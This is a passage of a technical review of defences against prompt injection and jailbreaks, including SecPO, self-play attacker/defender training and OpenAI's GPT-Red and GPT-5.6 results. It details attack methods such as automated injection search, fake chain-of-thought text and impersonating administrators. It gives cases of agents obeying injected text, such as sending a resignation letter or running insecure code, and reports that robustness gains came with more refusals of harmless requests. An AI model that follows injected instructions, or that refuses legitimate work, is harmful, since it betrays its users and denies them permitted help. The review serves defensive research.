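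These results do not directly contradict those of Nasr and colleagues, who counted an attack as successful if it worked on a single case. In the classifiers' tests, an attacker had to get detailed answers to most of a set of difficult questions, and many partial successes did not count. The classifiers also cover one narrow subject, so they can block suspicious text more readily than a general assistant could.

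The main tests include no automated search like Nasr and colleagues', and one result suggests that it would matter. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants also found none for the production system in about 1,736 hours of work, but this is limited evidence that none exist, because they had missed the ones in the two-stage system.

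## A direct comparison of template and optimised training attacks

In *SecPO*, an October 2026 paper on prompt injection, Chen and colleagues compared training on templates with training on optimised attacks, which Nasr and colleagues had not done. They took the recipe for Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve broken defences, and replaced its template attacks with optimised ones. They also designed a new loss and measured its effect separately.

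### Meta-SecAlign's templates

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built their training data from a public collection of ordinary instructions. Each example pairs a user's request with some data, into which they inserted a second, unrelated instruction. This instruction comes at the start of the data in 45% of examples, at the end in another 45%, and after a fake reply in the remaining 10%. The fake reply makes the user's request look finished.

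Each example also has two replies, both written by the undefended model. The preferred reply answers the user's request with the injection removed, and the rejected reply answers only the injected instruction. This gave 19,157 examples without human labelling.

Small details of the templates mattered a lot. An earlier recipe, *SecAlign* (2024), always put the injection at the end of the data. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the Meta-SecAlign team trained this way learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, even when that was the user's own request. It completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, compared with 84.5% when the injection's position varied during training.

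Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model to favour one reply over another. The loss for one example is:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\right)$$

Here $x'$ is the request with the injected data, $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns a reply the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the undefended model, kept fixed as a reference, assigns it $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's rises relative to the same ratio under the reference model.

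### 240 attempts per example

Chen and colleagues kept the requests, the data and the way of producing the two replies, but searched for a better wording of each injection. Their inner loop uses a version of PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites an attack on another. For each example in a batch, the loop runs as follows:

1. Write the injected instruction in eight different ways, using templates such as claims of authority, urgency or role play.
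2. Insert each version into the data and collect the current model's reply.
3. Have a judge model score each reply from 1 to 10 for progress towards the attacker's goal, and suggest improvements.
4. Have an attacker model rewrite each version in the light of the replies, scores and suggestions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each of the eight searches has tested 30 versions, then keep the highest-scoring of the 240.

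The model then trains on the selected injections, whether or not they succeeded.

Over the whole dataset, the search needs about 4.6 million replies from the model being trained. For Llama 3.1 8B, the run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, not counting the attacker and judge models, which ran on Google's commercial service. Meta-SecAlign trained the same model in at most 4 GPU-hours on slightly older GPUs. The optimised attacks therefore multiplied the GPU time by about 70, whereas seven-step PGD training of an image classifier multiplies it by about eight.

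### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

The main test used SEP, a benchmark of ordinary requests with a different injected instruction in each. Chen and colleagues kept three adaptive attacks out of training and ran each on 1,024 cases. The first was the evolutionary search from Nasr and colleagues' study. The second was a branching search, in which an attacker model develops several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. Both could test up to 800 injections per case. For the third, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, on 100 questions from another dataset, then froze the attacker and gave it ten tries per case. The static test replayed six templates on 9,160 cases.

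| Training attacks | Loss | Static test | Evolutionary search | Branching search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Templates | DPO | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Optimised | DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Optimised | SecPO | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

Training on optimised attacks instead of templates, with the loss unchanged, cut the success rates of the adaptive attacks by a factor of 2.7 to 4.0. The new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 3.4. The static test showed neither improvement. The template-trained model even scored slightly better on it than the model trained on optimised attacks with the same loss, so a developer relying on that test would have chosen the much weaker defence.

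The success rates seem reliable. An attack counted as a success only if three judge models, voting three times each, all agreed that the model had carried out the injected instruction. This rule made no mistakes in a manual check of 1,024 replies. The benchmark's own rule, which looks for a telltale word, counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one.

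It is less clear which property of the optimised attacks explains the difference. Most of the template injections were bare instructions. The optimised ones started from more persuasive templates, went through up to 29 rewrites by a capable language model, and were selected as the most effective of 240 against the current model. The study did not include a useful control, training on rewrites chosen at random, which would have kept the same variety of wording without the selection.

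Variety alone could account for part of the gain. During the run with the new loss, the search rarely found effective injections after about the 30th of roughly 75 updates, so the model probably spent more than half its training on attacks that had failed against it. But when Hu and colleagues trained models on jailbreak prompts, the most effective prompts gave about twice as much protection as the least effective ones, so selecting effective attacks probably matters too.

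### Replacing the insecure reference

The new loss corrects a side effect of DPO. Under idealised conditions, minimising the DPO loss has the same solution as maximising a reward for good replies minus a penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x',y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x')\right)$$

The reward is $r$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' replies to the same injected input. The solution is the reference model's own distribution, reweighted by the reward:

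$$\pi^*(y\mid x')\propto\pi_0(y\mid x')\,e^{r(x',y)/\beta}$$

The penalty makes sense when the reference behaves well and training only needs to adjust it. Here the reference is the undefended model reading an injection, which it nearly always follows.

Suppose only two replies are possible, and the undefended model gives the attacker's reply 99% of the time when the injection is present (odds of 99 to 1). If the reward divides those odds by 1,000, to about 0.1 to 1, the trained model still gives the attacker's reply 9% of the time. Suppose also that the undefended model gives that reply only 0.1% of the time without the injection. Applying the same reward to those odds instead would lower the rate to about one in a million.

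Chen and colleagues therefore asked what an ideal reference would do. It would respond to an injected input as if the injection were absent, and it would respond to a clean input exactly as the undefended model does. Calling the ideal model $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ and the clean input $x$, these two requirements combine into one:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x')=\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x)=\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$$

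Nobody has such a model, but its behaviour on the training examples is easy to compute, because the developer made each injected input from a clean one. Substituting it for the reference gives the SecPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The only change is that the undefended model now reads the clean input. For a single example, the two losses push the parameters in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. Call the expression inside $\sigma$ the margin, $m$. Then:

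$$m_{\text{SecPO}}=m_{\text{DPO}}-\beta\Delta$$

$\Delta$ measures how far the injection shifts the undefended model towards the attacker's reply, in log-odds. The size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, so it shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. If $\Delta$ is 50, $\beta\Delta$ is 5. When the DPO margin reaches 3, the DPO update is only 5% of its maximum, and the model learns little more from the example. The SecPO margin is then $3 - 5 = -2$, and its update is still 88% of the maximum. The new loss therefore continues to train the model on the injections that most influenced the undefended model.

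The derivation assumes unlimited data and a particular statistical model of preferences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show their fixed pairs of replies fit that model. With ordinary DPO, a smaller $\beta$ would also loosen the tie to the undefended model and might have produced some of the same gain. The team did not explore such settings systematically because of the resources adaptive tests require.

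### The new loss trained on templates

A complete experiment would also run the three adaptive attacks against a model trained on templates with the new loss. Chen and colleagues trained such models but report only other measurements. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new loss lowered the average log-probability of the rejected replies to about −700, compared with −400 under DPO. However, making one stored reply less likely does not guarantee resistance to new attacks.

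They tested the combination on Qwen3.6 27B, a newer open model with more than three times as many parameters, using fixed attacks against agents. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.7%, compared with 2.2% under DPO. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans in response to what they read, the rate was 1.1%, compared with 4.8%. Models trained on templates had passed tests with fixed attacks before, so these results are little evidence of whether the new loss needs optimised attacks to be effective.

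Results for SecOPD, a related method from an overlapping team, suggest that a better training objective can largely stop one adaptive attack without optimised training data and still leave the model highly vulnerable to another. In SecOPD, the model being trained writes a reply to an injected input, and the undefended model scores every token of that reply while reading the clean input. Like the SecPO loss, this uses the undefended model's behaviour without the injection as the standard. The model's public description on Hugging Face, *Qwen3.6 27B SecOPD*, reports that the trained attacker succeeded against it 9.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. But when Chen and colleagues ran the evolutionary search against a model trained with SecOPD's original, unoptimised data, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases.

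### Attacks saved from another model

Chen and colleagues' results on Qwen3.6 27B complicate the lesson from computer vision that the inner loop has to keep attacking the current model. They trained Qwen on a fixed dataset of injections saved from the Llama run, paired with Qwen's own replies, and ran no search against Qwen during training. This took 56 GPU-hours.

| Test | No defence | Templates, DPO | Saved attacks, DPO | Saved attacks, SecPO |
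|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, static test | 98.9% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| SEP, evolutionary search | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| SEP, branching search | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| SEP, trained attacker | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, evolutionary search | 81.3% | 78.8% | Not tested | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | Not tested | 7.6% |

Of the 80 AgentDojo cases, the search broke 65 with no defence, 63 after template training and 7 after training on the saved attacks with the new loss. The last figure, 8.8%, is imprecise because there were so few cases, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.6% to 17.2%. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B Instruct SecPO*, the model's public description, gives 5.0%, or four cases. Both figures are far below the 78.8% after template training. None of the training examples involved an agent using tools, so the protection also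 carried over to a different kind of task.

Chen and colleagues used 1,838 cases from DTaP, a large benchmark of agent tasks. Its attacks are fixed, but they exposed the weakness of template training almost as clearly as the adaptive attacks did. Fixed attacks can therefore reveal this weakness if they are strong enough.

The saved attacks did not achieve all this alone. When Qwen was trained on them with DPO, the evolutionary search still succeeded in 60.9% of SEP cases, compared with 29.2% for Llama, which was trained on fresh attacks. Saved attacks could be weaker, or the gap could come from differences between the two models. Running a fresh search while training Qwen would settle this, but nobody did. The AgentDojo improvement came from combining the saved attacks with the new loss, and no test there separates their effects.

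SecOPD is a cleaner test of the saved attacks because Chen and colleagues changed only the injections in its training data. This change reduced the success rate of the evolutionary search from 86.7% to 34.4%, of the trained attacker from 9.0% to 0.4%, and of DTaP's fixed attacks from 48.4% to 15.5%. Saved attacks therefore helped with three different training objectives.

The closest equivalent for images is Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble training, which used attacks generated on other networks. It helped against transferred attacks but not against attackers who had the network's weights. Training on saved injections did better in one respect, because it protected Qwen against attackers who searched directly against it, though they saw only its replies. Chen and colleagues ran no gradient attack on the Qwen model, so they have not yet tested whether training on saved text attacks protects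 a model against attackers who have its weights.

Two features of prompt injection may make saved attacks more useful than they were for images. First, a persuasive sentence probably works on many language models for similar reasons, while the best change to a picture depends more on the particular network. Second, the language model receives a reliable label for untrusted text, so it can learn a general rule to ignore instructions in it. An image classifier isn't told which part of a picture an attacker has altered.

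### How different the test attacks were

The three adaptive attacks were new to the defended models, but two of them, the branching search and the evolutionary search, have much in common with PAIR, the training attack. In all three of these searches, a language model proposes wordings, a judge scores the results and the better wordings shape the next proposals. The test searches had more than three times the training budget and organised their candidates differently, but they looked for the same kind of text. The comparable test in vision would be to train with PGD and attack with another gradient search under the same limit on pixel changes.

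The trained attacker differs more, because reinforcement learning changes its weights instead of refining one injection at a time. But it also writes fluent instructions, and it is less persistent, because it gets ten tries per case and does not learn further during the test.

Gradient attacks test generalisation better because they produce strings unlike anything in the training data. Chen and colleagues ran Zou and colleagues' search against their Llama models with full access to the weights. The search succeeded 8.7% of the time against the model trained on optimised attacks with DPO, and 5.8% of the time when the new loss replaced DPO. It succeeded 15.4% of the time against the model trained on templates with the new loss. Training on fluent attacks thus gave some protection against gibberish, although R2D2 had gained little protection against fluent attacks from training on gibberish.

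A second attack used the model's embeddings to imitate the markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. After training on optimised attacks, it succeeded 9.7% of the time with DPO and 10.6% with the new loss, compared with 6.0% after training on templates with the new loss. The template data included fake replies with imitation markers, which may explain why template training did better against this attack. A search that keeps the highest-scoring attacks can leave out a known attack that a developer would have included by hand.

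Low success rates for gradient attacks should also be read cautiously. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that the original SecAlign resisted almost all injections found with Zou and colleagues' search, but the paper also presents attacks designed around the models' architecture that break defences of this type. Model size may matter too. In a different test using Zou and colleagues' search, *Meta-SecAlign* reports success rates of 20.7% on its 8-billion-parameter model and 47.1% on its 70-billion-parameter one. This difference makes the lack of a gradient attack on the larger Qwen model more important.

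The most surprising transfer was to images. An adaptive attack that writes instructions onto an image, with up to 1,600 tries, succeeded against the template-trained Qwen model in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal. It never succeeded against the model that Chen and colleagues had trained on the saved text attacks. The perturbation set had not included images, but the image attacks, like the text attacks, relied on written instructions in a part of the input marked as untrusted.

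### Ordinary tasks, and the attacks that still work

Training on optimised attacks with the new loss did little harm to ordinary performance. Across six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, Llama averaged 46.9% without a defence, 47.3% after template training and 47.5% after training on optimised attacks with the new loss. Optimised attacks with DPO gave a similar average of 47.1%, but the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer fell from 24.0% to 19.4%. With the new loss, that share was 23.7%.

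A model trained to ignore instructions in its data might also fail to use legitimate information there. AgentDyn tests for this with harmless tasks, such as buying replacement shoes if the current pair has a poor rating. The Qwen model trained on saved attacks completed 43 of 60 tasks, the same number as the undefended model. The template-trained model completed 46, a difference too small to draw a conclusion from. All these results are for models with extended reasoning turned off.

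The attacks that still worked on AgentDojo also took more queries and cost more money after training on saved attacks. A successful search took 109 queries and cost $5.92 on average against the template-trained Qwen model, compared with 227 queries and $34.90 against the model trained on saved attacks. These averages leave out failed searches, which an attacker also has to pay for. If every failed search used all 800 queries, the attacker needed about 325 queries per success against the template-trained model and about 8,600 against the model trained on saved attacks.

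Chen and colleagues examined the 147 attacks that succeeded against their Qwen model on AgentDojo and DTaP. Many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a programming environment. According to a file in the project, the tests required an extra piece of code, which used an outdated and insecure hash function (a way of turning data into a short fingerprint). The agent made the repair and also wrote and ran the insecure code. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user could easily have missed the attack.

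## Attacker models trained alongside defenders, 2025 to 2026

The SecPO team searched for new injections before each update, but the language model that wrote them never changed. An attacker that learns from its successes might find attacks that a fixed one would miss. In *self-play*, developers train an attacker model and a defender model against each other with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward the attacker for causing a valid failure, meaning one that stays within the threat model, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its assigned task.

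### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from a plain harmful or harmless request. The model rewrites the request to disguise its nature, then answers the rewritten version without access to the reasoning behind the rewrite. A judge model decides whether the request and the reply are each harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains.

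This has the same structure as the min-max problem for images, with a trained model in place of the gradient search. Let $r(x,y)$ be the judge's score for the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, with harmful replies below zero and refusals at zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the equilibrium strategies are $\pi_A$ for the attacker and $\pi_D$ for the defender, then for every prompt $x$:

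$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,\pi_D(x))\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi_A}\left[r(x',\pi_D(x'))\right]\ \ge\ 0$$

If the first inequality failed, the attacker would switch to $x$. If the second failed, the defender would do better by refusing everything. So the average score is at least zero on every possible prompt, including ones nobody has tried. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that this guarantee covers only the average score. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best reply even to prompts the attacker never sends, and prove that every individual reply is then safe.

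Neither theorem establishes much about a real model. "Safe" means only that the judge classifies the output as safe, a model that refuses everything also qualifies as safe, and nobody has shown that training reaches an equilibrium.

### Fixed and trained attackers on small models

Like the two teams above, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared a trained attacker with a fixed one, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a static set of disguised harmful requests. Each team used a different judge, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

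| Study | Defender | Fixed attacks or attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7% | 19.8% |

The third result is the opposite, and over-refusal may explain part of the disagreement. WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests that look harmful. With the trained attacker, Liu and colleagues' model answered fewer of these (80.6%, compared with 89.4%), while Wen and colleagues' model answered more (96.8%, compared with 91.6%). In both studies, the model that resisted more attacks also refused more harmless requests. Neither study held the refusal rate constant, which a fair comparison would require.

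Paulus and colleagues' result is cleaner because general performance stayed the same whether or not they trained the attacker. But other details of the method mattered more. The attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when their judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. It rose to 49.5% when the newest version of each model, rather than a running average of recent versions, generated the training text.

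They also changed the attacker's goal. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal. Their attacker instead had to get a useful answer to a harmful request, or a refusal of a harmless one, so it learned to make each kind of request look like the other. They used separate models for the two roles because they argued that a model able to write harmful attacks is itself unsafe.

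They then ran three adaptive attacks that had played no part in the training. The table gives success rates on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | Attacker model refining a prompt | Branching search | Zou and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

The gains against unfamiliar attacks are large, and they extend to optimised gibberish even though the training attacker wrote only readable text. However, the attacks ran at their default settings, and Nasr and colleagues had shown that a larger budget can make attacks much more successful. The study's other model, Llama 3.1 8B, also refused more harmless requests after training. It answered 69.9% of those in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8%.

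Wen and colleagues' defender remained vulnerable in longer conversations. An attack program that spreads each request over several messages succeeded on 94.9% of requests before the defender's training and 85.4% after it. A request counted as a success if any of ten strategies worked.

### A web agent trained against past attackers

In self-play, a defender that learns to resist one kind of attack may forget how to resist an earlier one, and the attacker can then return to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, dealt with this by keeping every earlier version of the attacker and training the defender against one drawn at random in each episode. The attacker always faced the newest defender, so it had to look for new weaknesses.

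The ARLAS method trains web agents to resist prompt injection. The attacker adds text to a web page and wins if the agent leaks private information about its user. The agent wins only by completing the task. If the agent fails the task without leaking anything, both lose, so the attacker gains nothing by only disrupting the task.

Against the trained attackers, the agent leaked less as training went on. There was almost no gain against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen3 14B. Such low starting rates leave little room for improvement, so this is weak evidence against the method. An agent given the same training without an attacker got worse, at 8.0%, which suggests that the attacker helped Gemma by more than the 0.9-point gain. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has since extended self-play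 to agents with a wider range of tools and attacks, and reports better robustness with general ability maintained.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a trained attacker that the company uses to look for injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

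In one attack the attacker model found, an email in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It has already sent one retrained agent to all Atlas users. The process resembles the red-team rounds of 2022, but a program searches for the attacks and the rounds are much closer together. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update. It expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

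### Rules that a program can check

Three months later, OpenAI published a controlled study of a simpler problem. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respect the *instruction hierarchy*, which gives priority to the system message, then the application developer, the user and the output of tools. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones.

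The training tasks are deliberately easy, such as never revealing a PIN or always replying in a certain format. A short program can check whether the model followed the rule, whatever the attacker wrote. Judge models are easier to fool, and models trained with reinforcement learning tend to learn how to do it. Some tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. When Guo and colleagues left these out, the model's average score on over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

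Here the attacker was a model without safety training. For each task, it could test a limited number of drafts on the current defender and use the results to revise them. The attacks therefore became harder as the defender improved, even though the attacker's weights were fixed. This procedure is similar to SecPO's inner loop.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and paid 127 people to attack it adaptively. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type.

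| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

People tried harder against the trained model but succeeded only a third as often. This is better evidence than a static test, though the tasks were of the same types as in training. The trained model also resisted 100% of the attacks in an internal set of fixed prompt injections, up from 44% before. Its ordinary answers got slightly worse, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

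Guo and colleagues then froze the trained defender and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and kept rising, though more slowly when a monitor checked the defender's replies. Training against a fixed attacker, even one that could query the defender, had therefore left weaknesses that a learning attacker could find.

### GPT-Red's threat model and training

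OpenAI next trained attacker and defender together, on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that the company built to find prompt injections and keeps for internal use. In a typical agent task, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not protected files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually receives the user's latest message and the text it will replace, and it can send the defender a limited number of trial attacks. Sometimes it also receives the defender's full record, often with token probabilities, which is more than most real attackers would get.

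Wallace and colleagues built most of the training tasks from ones that OpenAI already used to teach its models useful skills, such as browsing, handling email, calling software functions and writing code. Each round of training runs as follows:

1. Choose a task, a defender model and a place where untrusted text enters the task.
2. Give the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data or deleting a folder.
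3. Let the attacker test and revise drafts on the defender, then submit one final attack.
4. Check that the attack obeys the threat model, and give it no reward if it does not.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue from that point.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it completed the user's task safely.
7. Update both models.

Step 4 matters because training reinforces any shortcut that increases the attacker's reward. An attacker that could rewrite the whole tool response might succeed by removing information the user needs, which would teach the defender nothing about injections.

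Early GPT-Red runs used a single defender, and the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, because that was the easiest way to earn rewards from an opponent with a particular weakness. To keep the attacker from specialising, later training used many defenders, each robust to different attacks, so the attacker had to probe each one to find out what worked. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had adapted to its opponents. ARLAS also used multiple opponents, but there a single agent faced many attackers to keep it from forgetting.

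GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning phase of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest publicly described safety training run. Wallace and colleagues give no absolute figure. An outside group could repeat SecPO's 288 GPU-hour run, but not a run the size of GPT-Red's.

### Frozen attackers, query access and self-play

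A smaller experiment shows the effect of self-play more clearly. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model on the IH-Challenge tasks against each of three attackers: a frozen model that wrote attacks from instructions alone, a frozen model that could also test drafts on the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. They measured each defender's average robustness on held-out tests of direct prompt injection, where the attack comes from the user or developer rather than a tool. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

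This comparison supports replacing IH-Challenge's frozen attacker with a trained one. However, it covers only direct injections against a small model, and OpenAI did not repeat it at the scale of GPT-5.6.

Another test separated the effect of adaptation from that of repetition, which the *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark had not done. A frozen attacker was given the same number of queries to make either independent attempts or a sequence of attempts in which it could use the results of earlier ones. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

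Self-play also produced a new kind of attack, the *fake chain-of-thought*. The injected text imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, and the model then treats the attacker's plan as its own. These attacks appeared only late in training, after simpler attempts to override instructions had stopped working. Another research group discovered the same idea independently.

### How strong an attacker GPT-Red is

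OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT-Red*, reports that the model found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a 2025 public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

Self-play explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5, which was not trained that way, did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still. The 13% appears to be an average over human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one contestant could break. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the contestants together broke every scenario that the search program also tried. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

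GPT-Red also worked outside OpenAI's test sets. The company gave it a description and a simulation of Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on the simulation, where failed attempts would alert nobody, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

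On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red in self-play against other defenders before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues describe sorting a set of attacks by strength, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and testing it on the stronger half. This suggests that much of the training used stored attacks. In that respect, GPT-5.6 resembles the Qwen model that the SecPO team trained on injections saved from another model's run.

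OpenAI reports very different results depending on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Share defended |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 99.95% |
| Human injections from the 2025 competition | Fixed, written against other models | 100% |
| Indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, with queries to GPT-5.6 | Over 96% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Includes the strongest saved attacks | 50% to 89% |

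The first figure, a failure rate of 0.05%, has had the most attention but is the least informative, because it measures resistance to the attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 trained on. Models given one-step adversarial training in 2016 also did very well against the attack used to train them. GPT-Red's attacks are far more varied than one-step gradient attacks, so the comparison is only partly fair, but the test can't reveal attacks that GPT-Red doesn't produce. The perfect score on human attacks comes from a static test, and Meta-SecAlign had also done well on a static test before a search found attacks that broke it.

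The third row is more informative, because GPT-Red searched for new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios kept out of training. Its success rate fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards, to under 4%. This is an average over attempts, so an attacker with many tries would be more likely to succeed. However, the test left out the safeguards around the model in OpenAI's products. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in those products, that its cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models and cause legitimate users some inconvenience.

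The last row is the best guide to how well the training generalises. OpenAI held back one dataset from training for each broad type of task, such as web search, and held back agentic coding altogether. GPT-5.6 failed on between 11% and almost half of these cases. Some apparent failures are grading errors, and OpenAI chose the saved attacks for their strength, so ordinary use would produce far fewer failures. Still, the failure rate is hundreds of times the 0.05% for direct injections. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the whole difference, because the two figures concern different kinds of injection, but a developer who saw only the 0.05% figure would badly overestimate the model's robustness.

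Earlier models did worse on all of these tests. On a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI made many other changes between those models, and it had used weaker versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The trend therefore doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, although it is hard to see what else would have caused such a large change on this one kind of attack. OpenAI reports that the training didn't affect general abilities or make the model refuse legitimate requests, but gives no figures for either.

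Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against their finished defender, and the attacker's success rate rose. Wallace and colleagues do not report running this important test on GPT-5.6. A new attacker, trained from a different starting model and rewarded only for beating GPT-5.6, would show whether self-play had removed most of the weaknesses or only the ones that GPT-Red tends to find.

### Tests by other companies

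TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these results come from OpenAI's own tests and still need independent confirmation. Some outside evidence comes from Anthropic, which measured a 3.1% success rate for single injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, close to OpenAI's own result for indirect injections. Anthropic is a competitor, but it had no part in training GPT-5.6, and its test did not involve GPT-Red. However, the test appears to have used replayed injections, so an attacker who adapted to GPT-5.6 would probably do better.

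GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the jailbreak in *For Research Purpose Only* much better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, so this improvement may come more from OpenAI's other safety work.

One test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came closer to the missing test. In it, the attack program succeeded in 7 of Gray Swan's 40 coding scenarios. An outside company built the program, so its attacks are less likely to resemble those Anthropic trains on. But Gray Swan did not train it further against Sonnet 5, so its success rate is more likely to understate than overstate what a fully adaptive attacker could achieve.

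## Where the comparison with images breaks down

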